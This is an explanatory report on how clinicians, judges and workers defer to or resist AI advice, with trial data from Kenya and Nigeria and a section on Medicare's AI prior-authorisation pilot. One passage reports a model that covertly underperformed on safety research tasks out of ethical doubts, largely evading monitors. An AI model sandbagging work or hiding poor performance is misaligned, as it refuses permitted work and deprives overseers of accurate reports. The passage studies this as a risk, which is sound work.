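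The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians then judged the reported events. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group each patient was in.

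Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients seen with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 seen without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 favours the tool, but this interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish a benefit. Fourteen patients seen with the tool and 17 seen without it died or went to hospital, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool.

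The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. Officers with the tool had higher odds of a better rating for their diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74), their treatment plan (1.71) and the completeness of their notes (1.68). If half of the treatment plans written without the tool met some standard, an odds ratio of 1.71 would raise that share to about 63%.

The model cost about 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. However, the share of feverish patients who received antibiotics was similar in the two groups, and so was the share whose antibiotic treatment was correct.

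### Why the raw and adjusted results point in different directions

The raw treatment failure rate was slightly higher with the tool (2.2%) than without it (2.0%), an odds ratio of 1.08. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, which favours the tool. NPR reported the adjusted result, as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, while the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw rates.

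The likely explanation is that the two groups drew different shares of their patients from each clinic. The trial randomised officers, who worked at different clinics and saw different numbers of patients. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients seen with the tool but only 9% of those seen without it. The Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%, respectively. If some clinics have more treatment failures whatever the officers do, the group with more patients from those clinics will look worse.

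Suppose there are two clinics, and the tool cuts failures by a quarter in both.

| Hypothetical treatment failures | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 12 of 300 (4%) | 18 of 600 (3%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 7 of 700 (1%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 19 of 1,000 (1.9%) | 21 of 1,000 (2.1%) |

The combined rate is higher with the tool because most of its patients came from the clinic where failure was common. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Agweyu and colleagues' model deals with it by giving every clinic and every officer a separate baseline:

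log[p / (1 − p)] = a + bT + c + o

Here p is a patient's chance of treatment failure, and T is 1 if the officer had the tool and 0 otherwise. The terms c and o adjust the baseline for the clinic and the officer. The tool's effect is b, and e^b is the adjusted odds ratio. The officer term matters because a few busy officers with many failures can make up most of a raw total.

The adjusted figure is better because it compares patients in similar circumstances. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the statistical model moves each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so these 14 results are not independent evidence. The trial's best overall estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

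### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

The panel also examined 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. It rated 494 definitely safe and appropriate and 424 mostly so, about 92% in total. It rated another 40 neutral, 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 11 clearly so. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. In 71.6% of cases, the panel judged that the officer's choice to follow the advice or not was clinically unjustified.

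| What the officer did | Alerts | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 | 214 |
| Total | 1,000 | 284 | 716 |

In 701 of the 716 choices the panel faulted, the officer had not fully followed the advice. In the other 15, the officer had followed advice the panel thought they should have resisted. By the panel's judgment, under-reliance was therefore far more common than automation bias, at least for red alerts.

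The 71.6% may exaggerate the problem, because the panel worked from records and couldn't see the patient as the officer could. One of Penda's clinicians complained of red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient could not keep medicine down. An officer might also know that a drug is out of stock. In most of the faulted cases, the officer had followed part of the alert, and an officer who acted on the most important part could still have been marked down.

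Officers also had practical reasons not to follow the alerts. They told Obong'o and colleagues that the first version sometimes suggested drugs unavailable in Kenya and once classed a cough syrup as an antibiotic. The trial offered them no extra incentive to follow the alerts. A newer model than GPT-4o might give better advice, but officers already did not act on much of the good advice they received.

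Ignoring an alert can put a patient's life at risk. During the 2025 study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and a check of the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because the pop-ups were not yet reliable. A young adult with chest pain also died after seeing a clinician who did not have the tool. Silent checks had raised red alerts in that case, but the clinician could not see them. Reviewers judged both deaths potentially preventable.

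In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of the button-operated version by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records. Clinicians changed nothing in 62% of them. They acted on about 22% of the advice that could have reduced a risk to the patient, but 58% of the harmful advice ended up at least partly in their final notes.

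This may be because clinicians tended to leave their notes unchanged, which is a simpler explanation than that they were drawn to bad advice. When the researchers audited the most serious cases, they found that the model had mostly endorsed a mistake the clinician had already written down. A clinician who never changes a note will appear to reject good corrections and accept bad endorsements. Experiments that give doctors deliberately wrong advice can better separate this inertia from automation bias.

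### Why better decisions did not produce measurably better outcomes

The gains in the notes are compatible with the lack of a clear gain for patients. In the 2025 study, the tool prevented about 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits. If one treatment error in 20 leads to a treatment failure within two weeks, preventing 72 errors would prevent between three and four failures per 1,000 patients, which is well within the trial's plausible range. Many primary care patients have illnesses that clear up on their own, so a wrong prescription often makes no visible difference.

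An effect of that size is very hard to detect. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. The usual formula for the number of patients needed in each group, with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, is

n = 7.84 × 1.5 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and 1.5 is the trial's allowance for patients who share an officer. A fall from 2% to 1% requires about 7,000 patients in total before allowing for dropouts. A fall from 2% to 1.5%, close to what the trial estimated, requires about 32,000. For hospital admissions and deaths, which are rarer, Agweyu and colleagues put the number at more than 100,000.

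The officers in the comparison group may also have been unusually good clinicians. Penda already audited its officers' work. The trial began four days after the 2025 study ended, in largely the same clinics, so some officers assigned to work without the tool had probably spent the previous weeks learning from it.

The notes may have improved more than the care did. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar tool at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers wrote a plan for each patient, received feedback from an LLM and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient independently, and later rated the original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

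The health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. Academic physicians who read the notes preferred the revised plans, as the reviewers in Kenya had. But the physicians who had seen the patients found little or no improvement, and laboratory tests showed that the health workers were no better at detecting malaria, urinary infections or anaemia. The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were barely better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

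This complicates the case for getting clinicians to follow more alerts. The Kenyan panel, working from records, thought nearly all the red-alert advice was sound. In Nigeria, the model's recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the examining physician's decisions as towards them. The tools, staff and patients differed, so the Nigerian result doesn't show that Penda's alerts were wrong. But a reviewer who reads only the record is missing the same information as the model, and will tend to approve advice that fits the record even when it is wrong for the patient.

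Patients' behaviour is an imperfect measure too. In the 2025 study, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted. An officer who rightly refuses an antibiotic may therefore appear to have done worse.

Fourteen days is also too short to see most of the benefit of catching a long-term illness. But there was no sign of such a benefit in the diagnoses of high blood pressure. Officers who used the tool newly diagnosed it in 4.7% of the adults assessed, compared with 5.5% for officers without the tool, a difference that could be chance.

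## Experiments on how readily people give way to a machine

The Kenyan records left it unclear how readily clinicians accept an AI's bad advice. Researchers can test this directly by planting mistakes in a machine's output and counting how many people repeat them. Most such experiments test machine advice, where people see the machine's answer before they decide. In algorithmic review, people have already committed to a decision, and may be less willing to change it.

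### Doctors who received wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual reference sources. Half the physicians received unaltered suggestions, while the other half received suggestions in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

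Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each came from. The group with unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

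These averages cover all six cases, so they understate the effect of a wrong suggestion. If the groups did equally well on the three cases with sound suggestions, the second group got about 62% of the other three right. Wrong suggestions would then have lowered accuracy by nearly 30 percentage points, though most diagnoses were still correct. Only about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some of those who avoided the planted errors may never have seen them.

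*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did much worse. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but very experienced readers still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

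### Whether a machine makes bad advice more persuasive

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that bad information from any source has the effect Qazi and colleagues found. A wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter might mislead a physician just as badly. The trial can't rule this out, because all the suggestions came from ChatGPT. It also had no group working without suggestions, so part of the gap may be due to the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice.

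A trial with five groups could settle the question. Everyone would diagnose the same cases, and the suggestions would have the same wording whichever source the researchers named. Each letter stands for one group's accuracy.

| Suggestion | Presented as an AI's | Presented as a colleague's |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | A | B |
| Wrong | C | D |
| None | E | E |

The harm done by wrong AI advice is E − C, and the part due to the AI label is D − C. Suppose unaided physicians score 80% (E) and those given wrong AI advice score 60% (C). If physicians given the same wrong advice from a colleague (D) also score 60%, the objection is correct. If they score 75%, most of the harm comes from the AI label. Groups A and B are also needed, because physicians who follow an AI more often than a colleague, both when it is right and when it is wrong, may just trust it more, which is sensible if it is usually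 right.

To test algorithmic review, the researchers would ask physicians for a diagnosis before showing them the machine's suggestion. They would also record whether physicians looked at the reasons for the suggestion before changing their minds.

A wrong diagnosis does a hospital the same harm whichever explanation is correct, but the remedy depends on the explanation. If physicians accept any plausible suggestion, warning them about AI in particular will leave much of the problem in place. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* discusses an experiment in which physicians failed to filter out inaccurate advice. It notes that nobody can regulate what physicians tell one another, but designers can change how an AI system presents its advice.

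### Warnings and confidence signals

One such change had some success in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026). Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, and this time everyone's suggestions contained errors in three cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. For each case, this group saw an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, which the researchers produced by averaging the output of three LLMs from different families.

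Physicians with these signals scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score covered all six cases, including the three with sound suggestions. Distrusting every suggestion would have lowered physicians' scores on those three, so the signals can't have worked merely by making them distrust everything. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it doesn't show which of them helped.

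It is also unclear whether the physicians examined the suggestions more carefully or just deferred to the traffic light, which is itself a machine's review of another machine's advice. The traffic light may look better than it is because the researchers planted the errors, so the other three LLMs had no particular tendency to share them. They might well share a mistake that ChatGPT made on its own, since different LLMs' errors are strongly correlated.

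A warning may also make people defer less to an AI. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 university students played clinicians who classified tissue samples with an AI's help. One group learned that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, another learned that it was right 80% of the time, and a third group received no information. Warning students about errors reduced how much they adopted the AI's bias.

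### Physicians who kept trusting a useless classifier

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two online experiments with 223 physicians to test whether doctors notice that a system is unreliable once they have seen enough of its results. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new treatment and 30 as less sensitive. The physician chose whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

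The labels meant nothing, because patients in both groups had the same chance of recovery. At the end, the physicians rated the treatment's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with treatment minus the recovery rate without it.

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with treatment | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without treatment | 20% | 70% |
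| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, physicians withheld a useful treatment from many patients because of meaningless labels. Their attitudes towards AI did not significantly predict how far they followed the labels. In the second experiment, physicians came to believe that an ineffective treatment worked.

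The physicians had less evidence than 60 patients could have provided, because their own choices determined what they saw. In the second experiment, the average physician left only six or seven of the "highly sensitive" patients untreated, a small group to compare with those they treated. The labels were easier to test, since 70% of treated patients recovered in both groups. But a typical physician in the first experiment treated about 27 patients from one group and 17 from the other, so the two recovery rates could easily differ by 14 points by chance.

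An individual physician therefore had no proof that the labels were wrong. But luck would have favoured each group about equally often, so it can't explain why physicians rated the treatment 18.5 points higher on average for the "highly sensitive" group. They must have given weight to the label itself. Vinas and colleagues accept that this could be reasonable, because doctors learn to follow established classification systems and these doctors knew nothing else about the disease. Their belief that a useless treatment worked is harder to defend, though the AI was not its only cause. People often credit a treatment with recoveries that would have happened anyway, especially when most patients recover.

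The Kenyan officers failed to follow most red-alert advice in full. They had a patient in front of them and knew the common illnesses, which may be why they deferred too little rather than too much. People probably defer to a machine most when they have little knowledge of their own, which is also when they are least able to notice its mistakes.

### Blame as a reason to agree with the machine

A person can also give way without believing the machine, because disagreeing with it is risky. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in *NEJM AI* in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested one such risk with mock jurors. More than 1,300 members of the public read about lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. In one case the abnormality was a brain bleed, and the share of participants who sided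 with the patient depended on what they read about the AI.

| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and its all-clears are wrong at a stated rate | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

An AI that finds what the radiologist missed therefore makes the radiologist harder to defend in court. In a hospital that keeps the AI's output, every override leaves a record that a patient's lawyer could use. Both cases involved a missed abnormality, so they don't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who went along with a false alarm. If jurors forgive false alarms more easily than misses, a radiologist worried about lawsuits has a reason to accept the AI's alarms even when they look wrong. The experiment did not test whether radiologists respond to this incentive.

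Hospitals may be able to weaken it. A later experiment with 282 mock jurors, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, found that a radiologist's perceived liability also depends on the order in which the radiologist reads the scan and sees the AI's result.

Following an AI's advice can protect a doctor even when the treatment is unusual. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) described a cancer patient who was harmed by chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor had then given one of the two. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7. These are the average ratings from 1,202 US adults.

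| Dose the doctor gave | The AI had recommended it | The AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

For either dose, the AI's support raised the rating by 0.42 points. A doctor who followed the AI's advice to give a non-standard dose was rated about as reasonable as one who rejected that advice and gave the standard dose. German physicians, whose profession supplies the experts German courts rely on, also thought it less reasonable to reject an AI's standard advice than to accept it (5.31 compared with 6.03). The differences are modest, and real courts hear much more evidence than a short written scenario contains.

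Judges seem to respond to this kind of protection. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges already had access to an algorithm's prediction of whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested. In June 2011 the state began recommending that judges not require money bail from defendants whose predicted risk was low or moderate, but the method of calculating risk stayed the same.

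Lenient decisions rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants compared with high-risk defendants, for whom there was no new recommendation. The recommendation was based on a prediction the judges already had, so it should have had no effect if they had only wanted information. Some judges had probably ignored the predictions until the new policy required judges to consider them. Albright estimated that judges had used the predictions in about 80% of cases before the policy, and concluded that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the line between moderate and high risk.

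A simple model shows how cover from blame could do this. Let p be the chance that a released defendant reoffends or misses court, C the cost to the judge if that happens, and D the cost of detaining the defendant. The judge releases when pC < D, or p < D/C. If a recommendation absorbs an amount s of the blame, the condition becomes

p < D / (C − s).

With D = 1 and C = 4, the judge releases defendants whose risk is below 25%. If the recommendation reduces the blame by a quarter, this threshold rises to 33%, even though the judge has learned nothing new about the defendants.

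Albright inferred this explanation from the judges' decisions and did not measure blame directly. The judges may also have taken the recommendation as what the state wanted. Still, *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of criminal courts, describes judges who use risk scores to manage their own legitimacy. A judge who uses a recommendation to avoid blame has little reason to check whether it is right.

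### Reputation as a reason to resist it

People may also avoid following a machine because they don't want others to see them doing it. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 US freelancers on Upwork, an online labour marketplace, to categorise images. The workers gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer, which is close to an advisory review. An evaluator's ratings helped decide which 30% of the workers would get a second job at double the pay.

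Workers in one group knew that the evaluator would see only their final accuracy. Those in the other groups knew that the evaluator would also see how often they switched to the AI's answer. Making switches visible to the evaluator reduced switching from 30.5% of images to 26.2%, and accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Workers whose switches were visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers were no better at choosing when to switch.

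The workers knew that the evaluator had been told to judge how accurate they would be on the same AI-assisted task, so following good advice should have helped them. Almog also told one group that the evaluator had been told their records were strong, but this made no difference. When workers could choose which trait their public feedback would emphasise, those whose feedback would also reveal their AI use were more than twice as likely to choose confidence in their own judgement.

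Their fear was justified, at least when other workers judged them. In the second job, returning workers rated one another and marked people down for following the AI, even though their own pay depended on the accuracy of the person they were matched with. Three extra switches lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did. In a companion experiment, Almog found that people avoided the AI's advice in front of others even when the observers' opinions didn't affect their pay.

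These results are compatible with the evidence on blame. A juror considers one disaster and asks why the radiologist ignored a warning, while an evaluator looks at a long record and may wonder whether someone who keeps deferring to the AI has any judgement of their own. A radiologist could therefore follow the AI on a frightening scan but resist it on routine ones to avoid looking dependent.

An organisation could hide how often its staff change their decisions after an AI objects, and judge them on results alone. But that would make it harder to notice staff who accept every objection without reading it. It could show the record to auditors but not to the managers who decide on promotions, though nobody has shown that staff would trust this.

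### Endoscopists after three months with AI

People who defer to a machine for long enough may lose the ability to do the task without it, as Cho found among baseball umpires. The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen during the examination. The AI was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

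In the three months before they started using the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the fall.

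The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed capacity for patients on waiting lists. Examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) points out that the study lacked data on how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, a step where they could have missed growths by hurrying.

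Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, which is also below the 28.4% they had found before the AI arrived and gives another reason for doubt. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse. But a change in the patients or the workload could also have lowered both figures. Detection rates fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest at the start, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination, arguably the more important result for patients, hardly changed.

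In a longer study, Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists at one centre for three years, covering more than 4,700 matched examinations, and found no decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, reports that doctors who already found many adenomas improved even when working without AI, while those who found few neither improved nor declined. Some of the study's researchers had helped to develop the AI. Since one study found a loss of skill and the other did not, the risk to doctors is plausible but its size is unknown.

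The colonoscopy AI helps while the doctor is still searching. As with baseball's challenges, an AI that only checked a recording afterwards might do less damage to the doctor's skill, provided the doctor did not start to rely on that check.

### When giving way is right

Deference makes sense when checking the machine's reasons would do little good. Suppose a machine's objections are right with probability q, and a person who examines each one picks the correct side with probability r. If every mistake costs L and each check costs c, checking is better than always giving way when

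(r − q)L > c.

Suppose the machine is right in 81% of disagreements, as in the earlier worked example with correlated errors. A person who picks the right side 75% of the time after checking should always give way instead, even if checking is free. A person who picks the right side 95% of the time makes 14 fewer mistakes per 100 disagreements than one who always gives way, so checking is worthwhile if each check costs less than 14% of what a mistake costs.

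Many professionals seem to overestimate their own r. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of the judges in the study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it on bail, and that most of those judges made overrides that were no better than random. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), access to an LLM did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, although the LLM alone scored higher than the doctors. An essay in *JAMA*, as reported by *Medical Economics*, argues that where AI alone consistently beats doctors alone, it also beats doctors working with AI.

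These are averages, and private information can still justify an exception. The case for an override is much stronger when the person can name a fact the machine lacked than when they just feel that the machine is wrong.

The value of q also varies greatly between tasks. Forecasting is one field where machines have caught up with experts. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports that Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems. The professionals' team led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The spring 2026 result was similarly close, but a year before that the professionals had led by 20 points. An organisation that decided to ignore AI objections to its forecasts when the gap was that wide should have reconsidered by now.

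In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked AI models to choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and one below it. AI models can therefore improve in general without getting better at a particular kind of judgement.

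The two tests also use different standards. Forecasts can eventually be checked against events, whereas TASTE measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research is worth doing. When a model disagrees with a research funder's experts, the funder can't easily tell which of them is wrong. Until there is independent evidence that the model is better, the funder has no good reason to defer to it.

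### Faults that an average can hide

A good average score may also hide poor work on one kind of case. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that the company's GPT-6 Astra model did worse on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the researchers described the work as safety research, and about 16% when they described it as research to make AI more capable. The gap was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed it. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

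Those were coding tasks, so they don't show that an AI reviewer would behave the same way. But a similar fault would be especially hard to notice in a reviewer. Poor code may fail when someone runs it, but a careless review raises no objections, so it looks the same as a careful review of a sound decision. Staff who have learned to trust the system would then take the lack of objections as approval.

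An organisation could look for such faults by planting known errors in files that are identical except for the department, the subject or the stated purpose. If a reviewer catches 80% of errors in one kind of file and 70% in another, the organisation needs about 290 planted errors in each kind of file for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a test with 20 in each would usually miss it.

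## Medicare: paid contractors who use AI to review doctors' orders

Under prior authorisation, a health insurer may refuse to pay for a treatment that it did not approve in advance. The doctor decides what to order, and the insurer decides whether the order meets its coverage rules.

The practice is routine in Medicare Advantage, where private insurers run patients' Medicare plans. Those insurers made nearly 50 million such decisions in 2023, almost two per member, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors directly, required fewer than 400,000, or about one for every hundred patients.

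On January 1, 2026, traditional Medicare began a six-year pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers procedures that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain, electrical nerve stimulators and some skin substitutes for chronic wounds. AARP, which represents older Americans, reports an estimate that the pilot applies to 6.4 million people, nearly one in five patients in traditional Medicare.

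In WISeR, private companies use AI to review doctors' orders, and Medicare pays them a share of the money it saves. Penda's AI sent its objections to the clinician, who could ignore them, but in WISeR the payer starts the review, and a doctor who ignores the result doesn't get paid.

### How one request moves through the pilot

*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in rural Oklahoma who drives two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every three months for an injection in his spine. In February 2026, he learned on arrival that he now needed approval for the injection. He got it on a second trip about a month later. His clinic then wanted him to come a third time to fill in a form about how he felt, and he didn't go.

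The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the process in a legal decision, *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026). A request like Curry's goes through these steps.

1. The clinic sends the request and supporting records to the company that covers its state, either directly or through the contractor that processes Medicare's claims there.
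2. The company uses AI to judge whether the records meet Medicare's coverage rules. CMS expects an answer within three days.
3. If the company approves, Medicare will generally pay once the doctor has done the procedure and billed for it correctly. Only a licensed clinician can make the final decision to refuse.
4. After a refusal, the clinic can resubmit the request as often as it likes, and can ask for a discussion between the doctor and a clinician at the company.
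5. If the doctor does the procedure without approval and bills for it, the claims processor must reject the claim. The doctor or patient can then appeal.

A doctor may also skip the request and treat the patient first, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

So no one can appeal until the patient has had the treatment and Medicare has rejected the bill. If the company had refused Curry's request, no one could have appealed until his clinic had given him an injection it expected Medicare not to cover. If a clinic won't take that risk, the patient has to rely on the request being resubmitted.

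Resubmission seems to work fairly often. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* puts the approval rate in Texas at about 62% on first submission and 84% after further review. On those figures, 22 of every 38 initial refusals (58%) became approvals. Some of those refusals may have been mistakes, but others may have been correct responses to incomplete records. The company sees only what the clinic sends, which may leave out things the doctor knows about the patient.

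Medicare's claims processors still formally accept or reject each claim for payment, but they must follow the company's decision. GAO concluded that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies. Within the company, an AI's proposal to refuse is only advisory, because a clinician has to agree to it.

### What a company earns from a refusal

Medicare calculates the companies' pay "from requests that did not result in a paid claim", according to a CMS factsheet that GAO quotes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes the arrangement, says the companies receive up to 20% of the savings and argues that this rewards them for refusing care. By contrast, Medicare reimburses its ordinary claims processors for the cost of their reviews. Medicare already paid some other auditors based on their results, but those auditors look for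 overpayments after Medicare has paid the bill, so their mistakes do not delay treatment.

Two rules are supposed to discourage wrong refusals. A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and it earns less if it scores poorly on measures such as speed and accuracy. But according to CMS records that EFF obtained, a low score reduces payments by only 5% to 10%.

A simple calculation shows how much these rules can do. Let v be the price of a procedure, s the company's share of the savings, and a the chance that Medicare eventually pays anyway, because the clinic resubmits successfully or wins an appeal. The expected fee from a refusal is

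s × v × (1 − a).

The company earns nothing from an approval that leads to a paid claim. If a procedure costs $1,000 and the company's share is 20%, a refusal that stands earns it $200. If 58% of refusals later become approvals, as in Texas, each refusal earns the company $84 on average, or about $76 after a 10% cut for poor quality.

A successful appeal takes away the company's fee for that case, leaving it no worse off than if it had approved the request. Medicare would have to add a penalty to remove the financial gain from wrong refusals. In this example, the penalty would have to be about $145 for each reversed refusal. If only 10% of refusals were reversed, it would have to be $1,800, because the company would keep its fee for the other 90%.

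This doesn't prove that the companies refuse sound requests. They have contracts to keep, CMS can withhold their payments, and their clinicians have professional duties. Careless refusals also cost them money, because they have to review many of those requests again. But the pay gives them a reason to refuse in doubtful cases, and the chance of losing an appeal does little to deter them when appeals are rare.

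### Records from the first three months

EFF sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the pilot. It published about 1,000 pages in September. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced over 800 more on October 27. EFF chose which passages to highlight, but the documents are the agency's own.

Two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. Virtix Health, which handles Washington, refused more than it approved. The gap in refusals between Washington and Texas suggests that a patient's chance of approval might depend on which company reviews the request. It doesn't show that Virtix was too strict, because doctors in the two states may order different procedures or send different records.

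Many answers took longer than three days, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. A doctor in Ohio described watching three patients cry at the bedside while they waited to hear about a procedure to repair the spine.

CMS had noticed the trouble early. It wrote to four of the six companies between January and March, according to *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026).

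| Company and state | Date of letter | What CMS complained of | Company's written reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | February 6 | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | February 20 | Online portal still not working after an extension to February 5 | None in the released records |
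| Zyter, Arizona | February 27 | No decision letters to patients or doctors | Blamed a late start and technical faults, which it said did not affect clinical review |
| Virtix Health, Washington | March 17 | Blank or incomplete decision letters, and questionable patterns of refusals | None in the released records |

Most of these complaints concern administration, and a rushed launch could explain them without any fault in the AI. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. CMS kept the launch date, so Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Only the letter to Virtix includes concerns about the refusals themselves. Hanson points out that the letters don't show whether any patient lost medically necessary care.

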